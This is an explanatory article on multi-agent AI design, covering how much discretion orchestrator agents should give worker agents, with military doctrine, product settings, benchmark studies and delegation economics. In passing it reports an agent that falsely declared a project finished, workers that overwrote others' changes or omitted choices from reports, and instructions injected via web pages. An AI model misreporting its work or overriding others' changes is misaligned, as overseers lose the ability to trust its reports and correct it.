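# How Much Discretion to Give AI Agents That Work Under Another AI Agent

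## What it means for one AI agent to direct others

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps. The model calls a tool, such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result and chooses its next action. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, distinguishes centralized, distributed and hybrid ways of organizing them. In a centralized system, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the job, instructs the other agents and combines their results. The other agents are workers, though many products call them subagents, and the written instruction each worker receives is its brief.

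Whoever designs such a system has to decide how much discretion a worker has, meaning which choices it may make without asking. Armies have argued over the same question for two centuries, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### One run from request to merge

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to replace the shop's payment library, the packaged code that charges cards, with another vendor's. Early in the conversation, the owner mentions that the accounting department's software reads the wording of the refund error messages, so the wording can't change.

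The orchestrator searches the code and finds that the shop's checkout, refunds and monthly subscriptions call the old library. It assigns one worker to each and a fourth to test the whole shop afterwards. The brief for the refunds worker might name the files to change and the old and new libraries, and define success as passing the existing refund tests.

The worker then starts with its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the worker does not see the conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It gets a standing prompt for its role, the brief, a snapshot of the state of the code, and usually the project's files of standing instructions. Unless the brief or those files include the owner's remark about the error messages, the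 refunds worker has no way of knowing that the accounting software depends on their wording. It can tidy up the wording, pass every test and break the software.

The project files don't fully solve the problem either, because two of Claude Code's built-in workers, one for searching code and one for researching plans, skip them to keep research fast and cheap. Anthropic advises users to restate in their request any rule that such a worker needs.

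The orchestrator, in turn, doesn't see how the worker did its task. The worker may read forty files and abandon two attempts, but the orchestrator receives only the final report. That is much of the reason for using a worker, since search results and logs would otherwise fill the orchestrator's own context window. But the report can also leave out choices the worker made. If the new library rounds partial refunds differently from the old one, the refunds worker will pick some way of handling the difference, perhaps not the one the subscriptions worker picked, and may report only that refunds now work.

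In the last step, the merge, the orchestrator reads the workers' reports, checks whether the parts fit together, sends a worker back for corrections if they don't, and answers the owner. Claude Code labels each returned report as the worker's words, so that an instruction the worker picked up from a web page isn't mistaken for the user's. The label doesn't help the orchestrator catch honest mistakes. Qi and colleagues warn that in tightly coupled systems, where one agent's choices affect whether another's work succeeds, a single invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through successive rounds until its origin is hard to find. The orchestrator has to catch such an error at the merge, working from little more than summaries.

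Claude Code's one exception to the fresh start is a fork, a worker that inherits the entire conversation. A forked refunds worker would have known about the error messages. Anthropic recommends forks where any other worker would need too much background to be useful, and notes that a fork costs less than a fresh worker on tasks that need the same context. For reviews, however, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh worker because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation.

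### Five kinds of discretion

An agent's autonomy in the payment job consists of at least five separate quantities, and each can be high while another is low.

| Discretion over | Low setting for the refunds worker | High setting for the refunds worker |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Method | Replace each old call with its counterpart from a conversion list | Make refunds work through the new library by any design that passes the tests |
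| Sub-goals | Convert the refund code and touch nothing else | Also fix whatever stands in the way, such as an outdated test or a duplicate function |
| Resources and side effects | Edit three named files in a separate copy of the code and stop after thirty steps | Install packages, alter the database and send trial charges to the vendor's test system |
| When to report | Report after each file and wait for an answer | Report once, when refunds work or the worker has given up |
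| Handing work on | Do everything itself | Start further workers, perhaps one per currency, and write their briefs |

Methods and sub-goals are easy to confuse. A worker that restructures the refund function is choosing a method. If it decides that the shop's tax calculation also needs repair, it has set itself a new sub-goal, and the orchestrator may not find out before the merge.

An agent can have wide discretion in one respect and little in another, as two sample workers in OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, show. One, a code reviewer, is instructed to "review code like an owner", which leaves its method almost entirely open, but it runs in read-only mode and cannot change files. The other fixes faults in a user interface. It can edit files, but it is instructed to make the smallest defensible change and leave unrelated files alone. The fixer has more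 discretion than the reviewer over side effects and less over what to pursue, so asking which is more autonomous would not help a designer much.

The five also differ in how they are enforced. Limits on method and sub-goals are mostly written in the brief, which a model can misread or fail to follow. Software can enforce much of the rest. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists settings for the tools a worker may use, the number of turns it may take before it stops, and whether it works in an isolated copy of the code. A worker that lacks the tool for starting other workers cannot start any, whatever its brief contains.

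Software can check that a worker's report exists and has the right form, but it cannot easily check whether the worker mentioned the rounding problem. In a Codex feature for large batches, for example, each worker handles one row of a spreadsheet and must file its result exactly once. If the worker quits without filing, Codex marks the row as an error. Workers also cannot always ask the user about a doubt. As of July 2026, Claude Code did not give workers the tool for asking the user questions, so a worker with a doubt would naturally take it to the orchestrator.

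### Mission command and detailed command

Military doctrine calls the two ends of the range of discretion detailed command and mission command. Under detailed command, the superior prescribes both the aim and the method and expects exact compliance. Under mission command, the superior sets the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method.

The usual history of mission command begins on 14 October 1806, when Napoleon's forces beat the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussian commanders had learned strict drill and waited for orders, while French corps commanders moved on their own judgment. In response, reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst rebuilt officer education. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote the principle into his 1869 instructions for commanders of large units. He told them to order no more than strictly necessary and not to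 plan beyond what they could foresee. He also warned that an army would miss its chances if subordinates always waited for orders.

The 1933 German manual *Truppenführung* ("Leading Troops") went further. It let a leader change or drop a mission that no longer fitted the situation, but he had to report the change without delay, answer for the consequences and keep acting within the overall framework. Of the five kinds of discretion, the manual gave leaders wide discretion over sub-goals but none over when to report a departure.

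In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, an article in an Australian Army journal, Miller relays the political scientist Stephen Biddle's explanation of why armies moved toward mission command. As firepower gained range and accuracy during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, troops had to spread out to survive. Commanders could no longer see or call out to most of their subordinates, and decisions made on the spot were faster and better suited to the circumstances. After the Second World War, the British and the Americans adopted the German practice because they credited it with Germany's successes in ground combat. The US Army's 1982 field manual called for orders that specify what to do but not how, and mission command is now common doctrine across NATO and in Australia.

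This history is weaker evidence that the method works than its reputation suggests. Germany lost both world wars, and admirers of its command system have to blame the defeats on other things, such as air and naval warfare, industry and diplomacy. Miller also cites the historian David Stahel, who doubts that the German army practised mission command very much in the Second World War. Stahel argues that central control was more common at the tactical level, and that the celebrated independence higher up was often senior officers pursuing their own plans, which is not mission command under the doctrine.

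The US Army's Army Doctrine Publication 6-0 (2019 edition) gives seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commanders grant subordinates freedom on the basis of competence and trust, though AI agents may have no counterpart to the trust between officers. Shared understanding means that commanders and subordinates understand the situation and the purpose in the same way. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Mission orders assign a result and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates show disciplined initiative when they act without new instructions because the old ones have failed, but still pursue the commander's intent. Risk acceptance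 is the commander's willingness to take a considered risk instead of waiting for certainty.

Miller stresses that subordinates under mission command must still follow their superior's intent, so the practice is decentralized only by comparison with other styles. Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020), a paper by trainers on the US military's Joint Staff, quotes a senior officer who calls it a myth that mission command "equals less or little control". In that officer's view, an intent that everybody understands is itself a powerful means of control. The paper recommends tables that show who may approve which decision, and explicit guidance on who may take how much risk. It also advises commanders to vary how much freedom they give subordinates according to ability and the task.

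A brief written this way for the refunds worker would first state the purpose, which is that customers must get correct refunds through the new vendor and everything that depends on refunds must keep working. It would name the files and accounts that are off limits, ask the worker to report any change beyond the refund code immediately, and leave the design to the worker. Unlike a conversion list, that brief gives the worker a reason to find out what reads the error messages before rewriting them, even if the orchestrator forgot to mention accounting. The advantage of a list is that three workers who follow it will all handle rounding the same way.

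Military writers increasingly accept that kind of trade. Miller quotes the analyst Amos Fox, who complains that the US Army applies its mission command doctrine "in a prescriptive manner", as a rule rather than as one option among several. Australian doctrine now describes command as a spectrum, with prescriptive command at the centralized end and the right point depending on context. Miller thinks this change is wise, and the same approach suits designers of AI systems better than always choosing either end.

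### What products allow in late 2026

Vendors now offer similar basic controls for directing workers. OpenAI gives the main agent in its Agents API, a service for developers, tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt workers. Codex routes follow-up instructions to its workers, waits for all the requested results and combines them into one answer. The products differ more in who decides to delegate. In May 2026, Codex started workers only when the user explicitly asked, whereas the orchestrator in Claude Code can delegate on its own when a task matches a worker's description.

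An orchestrator can give a running worker more choice of method by sending it a message, but humans control the worker's permissions. A Claude Code worker treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary direction, including changes of course mid-task. But no message from any agent counts as the user's approval or can alter the worker's permissions. Codex workers inherit the user's restrictions, and if a worker needs a new approval when no human is available to give one, the action fails and the error goes back to the orchestrator.

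Vendors disagree most visibly about passing work on to other agents. The defaults below are the number of layers of workers beneath the main agent and the number of workers that may run at once. The third product, OpenClaw, is an open-source agent.

| Product and date | Layers of workers | Workers at one time |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 | 5 | 8 |

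OpenAI recommends staying at one layer unless a job specifically needs more, because with more layers a broadly worded instruction can set off repeated rounds of delegation that use up time and money. Anthropic let workers start their own workers in June 2026, according to its *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). In July the limit was a fixed five layers. By November the default was three, and users could change it.

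For bigger jobs, the orchestrator can write its plan as a program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature in which Claude writes a script that determines which worker runs next and holds the intermediate results. One run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents, and Anthropic's examples include a 500-file migration. Depending on the permission settings, the user can inspect the planned phases and the script before anything starts. This arrangement resembles detailed command in that the script fixes the sequence of the work in advance, though each worker may still have plenty of latitude within its own part.

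Other products give the directing agent less control. In Anthropic's Claude Code, members of an agent team can claim tasks from a shared list and message one another directly. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview feature of Antigravity, the company's coding product, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

Google reports that a team of AI agents, working with minimal human input, reproduced a light, playable version of AlphaZero, a program that masters board games by playing against itself. The team built both the training system and an application for human opponents. This shows what agent teams can build, but not which arrangement of authority made the result possible. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), from the coding company Cursor, addresses that question more directly. It compared older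 and newer swarms of agents building the database engine SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

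## Deciding which work to divide and which decisions to hand down

A designer can give a job to a single agent, to an orchestrator with workers, or to a group of equals that divide it among themselves. A single agent can draw on everything it has read when it makes each choice, but it does one thing at a time and its context window fills up. An orchestrator can run workers in parallel and still keep some choices for itself. In a group of equals, no agent has the authority to settle a question for the rest, so their work will conflict if they don't agree.

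The right arrangement depends mostly on how much the workers' tasks depend on each other. Suppose the shop owner wanted reports on three payment vendors before choosing one. Three workers could each write one without communicating, and if one misread a table of fees, the other two reports would be unaffected. Replacing the payment library is harder to divide, because checkout, refunds and subscriptions handle the same money. If the checkout worker rounds half a cent up and the refunds worker rounds it down, both can pass their own tests and some customers will still get the wrong refund.

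Disagreements of this kind become more likely with each question left open. Suppose a question about the new library has two defensible answers, and three workers each pick one at random. All three agree only one time in four, and with five such questions they agree on everything about one time in a thousand. Workers that run on the same model tend to choose alike, which improves those odds but also leads them to make the same choice when their choices should differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their separate lines of work the same name. An orchestrator can prevent both problems by answering the shared question once and giving each worker a different part.

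### Five arrangements on the same tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one of these arrangements and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In independent teams, workers never communicated, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator. Decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between workers. All the arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that the single agent had to itself.

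| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with independent workers | Change with an orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
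| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

An orchestrator raised success on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. Teams of equals did best on web browsing and office tasks, with relative gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on the software and command-line benchmarks, too few to make differences of a few percent reliable.

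Kim and colleagues rated Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so whether the steps depend on one another, rather than complexity, can explain why the results diverge so far. On a financial question, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and its search was too narrow. The orchestrator gave regulatory news, filings and the effect on operations to three workers, whose searches did not depend on one another. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third did necessary work, and the team's messages used up budget that the single agent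 could spend on reasoning.

An orchestrator that can do small jobs itself, as Claude Code's can, might avoid much of this loss by not dividing the job. The 70% drop for independent workers is an extreme case, because no agent in those teams read the answers before the system combined them.

The study's most striking figures concern errors. Kim and colleagues estimate a "trace-level error amplification" of 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for workers under an orchestrator, with a single agent at 1. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run. The measure uses the tokens in it, the units of text that models read and write, to estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent workers gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. For that, Kim and colleagues define a second, task-level measure:

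*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent)

Here *E* is the share of tasks that end in failure. It was 63.0% for independent teams and 53.4% for single agents, a ratio of about 1.18. For centralized teams it was 53.7%. The orchestrator offset the harm done by dividing the work, but on average it didn't make the team better than a single agent. It helped most with failures to use a fact the agents had already established, reducing their rate to 8.3% from a baseline of between 15.8% and 25.2%.

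Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's capability, the task and several measures of coordination. On configurations not used to fit it, the model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A version with only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little. Trace-level error amplification has no significant effect of its own. The full model is better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, against 54% for a model that uses capability alone. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limited ability to predict success rates on new kinds of task.

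They consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. However, the term that captures these diminishing returns is not statistically significant at the usual threshold after they correct for testing many effects at once. The finding is still a good reason to try a single agent first. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with stronger models, a single agent will exceed 45% on more jobs.

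Communication also adds turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7, and the number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. That limit applies to fixed and fairly small budgets, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A company that will use trillions of tokens on one project can run hundreds of agents, and its problem is keeping them from interfering with one another's work.

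### Cursor's route from equals to planners

In January 2026, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported on Cursor's attempts to coordinate many coding agents. In the first version, all the agents had equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that a write would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents, which were entirely free to choose their own sub-goals, still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish.

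Separating planners from workers solved most of this, though not at the first attempt. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the versions Cursor tried first. In one, a planner fixed the whole plan in advance, an executor handed out tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. Every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents that had started in the wrong direction could not change direction until the next round. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor, which soon began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself, create only a few narrow tasks and declare the project finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to giving one agent too many duties at once.

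In the version that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When it can split off part of the goal, it starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part. Workers take single tasks, work in their own copies of the code and have no information about the larger project. Each returns one report, including any uncertainties and departures from the task, to the planner that assigned the work. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. Its main product was a web browser that Cursor never meant for outside use and expected to have flaws.

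Cursor also learned that central control can go too far. It originally had a single agent, the integrator, that checked and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors had a similar effect. One small mistake could stop the whole system as workers left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other's repairs. Cursor now tolerates a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final repair pass before release.

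By the time of the SQLite trial later in 2026, Cursor had changed who decides what. In the old swarm, two planners could unknowingly design the same component twice. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Agents record the decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to its document. Lin also reversed an earlier judgment about merging. Workers had seemed able to resolve conflicts themselves in January, but in practice they overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts and, unlike the old integrator, steps in only when two changes collide.

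With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old swarm's code was spread over 54 packages, three of them for SQL, while the new swarm used nine. Cursor changed its version control, reviews and documents all at once, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from keeping design decisions with the planners. A poorly coordinated swarm could still succeed. With Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

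How decisions are divided also affects which models a designer has to pay for. In one of Cursor's SQLite runs, workers running on GPT-5.5 cost $9,373. In another, Opus 4.8 did the planning and a cheaper model did all the workers' tasks for $411, with similar quality. In web research, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers improved results more than a strong orchestrator did. A likely reason is that a research worker has to judge for itself which lead to follow and which source to believe, whereas Cursor's planners had settled the hard questions before the workers began.

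### A search for flaws and a game

Anthropic's August 2026 study includes one job with little coupling and one with a great deal. For the first, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. All had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million.

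That is about three times as many flaws per token, but coordination may explain little of the difference. The independent agents were told to search each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods seemed to find about as many flaws per token, so much of the swarm's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to outperform independent search in future. For now, there is good reason to run both searches, since they had only 12 flaws in common. The agents could do this job as equals because one agent missing a flaw doesn't undermine what another finds.

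The second job was to build a text-based fantasy game for the web in 12 hours. Anthropic varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions. In one version it told agents to form teams, in another it specified the teams, and in a third it named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed unsuited to humans.

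This seems to contradict Cursor's experience, in which hierarchy rescued the project. But the CEO's authority existed only in the prompt, whereas at Cursor planners did no coding, workers had no contact with one another, and the system delivered each report to the relevant planner. The trial was also unlikely to show which structure was better, because every game was so poor.

The choice of model mattered more. As swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked extensively on shared files and merged most of its changes. A designer therefore can't tell from a low number of conflicts alone whether agents are cooperating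 or avoiding each other.

Groups of equals can also be bad at pooling what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents had favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents had favored the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An orchestrator can have the same advantage if its workers' reports include the facts that matter.

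### Cognition, Anthropic and the single writer

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice a day apart. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called its post "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The post's author, Walden Yan, is quoted in *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's design principles, as writing that collaborating agents make for "fragile systems" because decisions end up too dispersed and the agents can't share enough context. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes Cognition's view that every action carries unstated decisions about style and unusual cases, and that those decisions can conflict when several agents write at once. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan also argued that good collaborators keep track of what their colleagues know and need to hear, and that models had not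 yet mastered this skill.

Anthropic had meanwhile built a research system with an orchestrator and parallel workers. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator split the task among workers and found the answers, while the single agent failed after slow, sequential searches.

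LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciled the two posts by pointing out that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. Two workers can read the same company filing without damaging it, but two that edit the same file can undo each other's work. The companies also disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggested. Cognition's business is coding, and Anthropic's approach was less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*.

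The 90.2% gain probably overstates the benefit of dividing the work. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, and ByteByteGo says they use about fifteen times as many as an ordinary chat. When Kim and colleagues held the budget equal on a web research benchmark, the team with an orchestrator gained 0.2%. The models and questions differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from additional computing, which parallel workers made practical.

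In April 2026, Cognition revised its position and now holds that "a narrower class works", in which additional agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time makes changes. In one such arrangement, a second agent reviews finished code without seeing the work that led up to it. According to ZenML, this reviewer catches an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. The coding agent has the user's request, so it decides which findings to act on. In another arrangement, a small, fast model can consult a more capable one. Cognition found its first small model too weak for this role, partly because it was bad at deciding when to do so.

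Cognition's third arrangement is harder to reconcile with the principle of a single writer, because several agents write at once. A manager agent splits a large job, such as a migration that touches several services, among child agents that work in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. The principle still holds if it applies to each piece of code that must be internally consistent, so that every piece has one writer and the manager decides how to divide the code. According to Cognition, the manager can read the full record of each child's work and send corrections during the task. It therefore has more information than an orchestrator that receives only final reports. The company dismisses loose swarms of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction".

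### When fewer workers do better

In 2026 Anthropic also published *Building multi-agent systems*, which recommends starting with one agent because some teams had spent months on elaborate designs only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. In the company's tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, and they often took longer overall. Anthropic sees a case for workers when they would keep the orchestrator's context clear, when parts of the job can run in parallel, or when a specialist with fewer tools and its own instructions would be more reliable.

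Designers often divide work by role, with separate agents to plan, write, test and review. When Anthropic tried this, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing by context instead. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the feature works as it does. Research on two different markets divides well, as do two components with an agreed interface, but successive phases of one feature and components that need constant back-and-forth are better kept with one agent. By this standard, the fourth worker in the payment example, which only tests the finished shop, is a sensible addition because it can run the tests without knowing how the code was written.

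Workers that were once useful can become unnecessary. Anthropic notes that stronger orchestrators can increasingly check results themselves, though a separate checker still helps when the orchestrator is weaker or the job needs special testing tools. Better ways of condensing a long conversation let one agent work longer before its context fills up. An agent with too many tools can search for the ones it needs instead of loading every description in advance. This cuts token use by up to 85% and weakens the case for specialists. Designers should test the single agent again whenever they adopt a stronger model.

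For jobs that do need several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) suggests an orchestrator and workers as the default. But one worker's discovery then reaches another only through the orchestrator, which may overlook its importance or leave it out of a summary. Where discoveries should constantly redirect other agents' work, as in some research, Anthropic recommends a shared store that every agent can read and write to. Such a system also needs a firm stopping rule, because agents can keep responding to one another indefinitely. In Kim and colleagues' web browsing results, agents that exchanged findings as equals did better than workers under an orchestrator, which fits this advice.

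### Which decisions stay with the orchestrator

Most of these results are consistent with the following rule. The orchestrator should keep decisions that two or more workers would otherwise each make and must agree on, and decisions that depend on knowledge it can't put in a brief. Workers can make the rest, since they see the code or the sources up close. To find the decisions that workers must agree on, a designer can ask whether two workers could answer a question differently and both pass their own tests. If they could, and the difference would matter, the orchestrator should answer the question.

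| Decision in the payment job | Who makes it | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| How to round partial amounts | Orchestrator | Checkout, refunds and subscriptions must agree |
| What a stored payment record contains | Orchestrator | Each part reads records that the others write |
| Whether refund error messages may change | Orchestrator | Only the orchestrator has heard about the accounting software |
| How to structure the refund code | Refunds worker | No other part depends on it |
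| Which of the vendor's documents to read | Each worker | Reading changes nothing for the others |

The orchestrator can settle the rounding question once, in a document that all three briefs cite, and then leave the workers alone. This keeps the decision central without sending all the work through a central gate, which was the mistake in Cursor's integrator. The US Joint Staff's trainers similarly recommend that human headquarters use tables showing who may approve which decision.

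Some shared questions emerge only after work begins. The refunds worker may be the first to discover that the new library rounds differently, and the other two need that information before they finish. According to ZenML, Cognition has not solved the problem of how a child agent can pass on a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing. Until there is a reliable way to do this, the orchestrator should look for shared questions before it starts any workers, and each brief should include an instruction to report any others promptly.

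When the orchestrator decides how much freedom to give a worker on the decisions it hands down, it should weigh the worker's better local knowledge against the risk that the worker will use its freedom badly, a trade-off economists have worked out formally. But if the orchestrator's list of shared decisions grows nearly as long as the job itself, a single agent should do the whole job.

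## Estimating how much freedom pays

Economists call this trade-off the delegation problem. In the standard form described in *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025), a principal decides how much discretion to give an agent who knows more about the situation but has somewhat different aims. Here the orchestrator is the principal and the worker is the agent. Bengt Holmström laid the foundations in work dated 1978 and 1984. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, he worked out when the principal should permit a single unbroken range of actions and showed that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

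### Four ways to settle one choice

Suppose the refunds worker has to decide how much of the shop's refund code to rewrite, on a scale from 0 (replacing only the calls to the old payment library) to 1 (rewriting everything). The right amount depends on the state of the code, which only the worker will read. The orchestrator considers every amount equally likely to be right. The worker aims too high by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. If *b* is 0.1 and the right amount is 0.4, the worker rewrites 0.5. The loss is the square of the miss, so missing by 0.2 produces four times the loss of missing by 0.1.

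| Arrangement | Expected loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No discretion: the orchestrator orders 0.5 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | *b*² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Discretion up to a cap of 1 − *b* (for *b* up to 1/2) | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| The worker reports and the orchestrator decides | 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |

A worker with full discretion always misses by exactly *b*. If the worker has no discretion, the orchestrator's best order is the midpoint, which can miss by as much as half the scale. Full discretion is better than none until *b* reaches about 0.29.

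That threshold shrinks as the orchestrator learns more. If it knows that the right amount lies within a range of width *w*, ordering the middle of the range gives an average loss of *w*²/12, and full discretion is better only while *b* is below about 0.29*w*. An orchestrator that has read enough code to narrow the answer to a range of width 0.3 should therefore give a worker with a bias of 0.1 a fixed order rather than full discretion.

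### Why asking loses information

The last row of the table comes from the theory of biased advice in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the right amount is 0.4 and the worker wants 0.5. If the orchestrator believes the report, the worker does best to report 0.5. An orchestrator that expects this will subtract 0.1, so the worker will exaggerate further, and the orchestrator can no longer rely on precise reports. Crawford and Sobel proved that the worker can then credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the right amount.

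At *b* = 0.1 there are two intervals, below and above 0.3. The orchestrator orders the midpoint of whichever interval the worker names, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the worker wants 0.4, which is equally far from both orders, so the worker gains nothing by naming the wrong interval. Each interval has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. At *b* = 0.3 the difference would be 1.2, more than the whole scale, so a report conveys nothing and the orchestrator might as well order 0.5. In the table, *N* is the number of intervals, the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is below 1.

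*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this kind of asking with full discretion. The principal loses information by asking and loses control by giving full discretion. Dessein found that the principal should prefer discretion unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the worked example, full discretion is better whenever a report conveys any information, which happens when *b* is below 1/4.

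This result is less certain when the agent also chooses what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who decides how much to learn about its own ideal action and how much about the decision-maker's. With full discretion, the expert learns its own ideal action and takes it. If it can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such one-sided research, so in some problems the expert gathers information that is equally useful to both. Asking for advice then works better than delegating. A refunds worker that must justify its design might look into what else reads the refund messages, although a brief could also tell it to do so.

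### Why the cap wins

At *b* = 0.3 the cap is 0.7. When the right amount is below 0.4, the worker overshoots by 0.3, as it would with full discretion. When the right amount is above 0.4, the worker wants more than 0.7 but must stop at the cap. The right amount in those cases averages 0.7, so the cap is what the orchestrator would order if it knew only that the worker wanted more than 0.7. The cap therefore reduces the damage from the worker's bias at the high end while still using its knowledge at the low end.

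When the bias *b* is 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and affects only one case in five, so it reduces the loss from full discretion by 13%. When *b* is 0.3, the cap affects three cases in five and reduces the loss by 40%. At this larger bias, full discretion is slightly worse than a fixed order, but capped discretion produces a loss about a third smaller than the fixed order does. A designer who compares only full discretion with a fixed order would therefore choose the fixed order, even though the worker's judgment is still useful under a cap.

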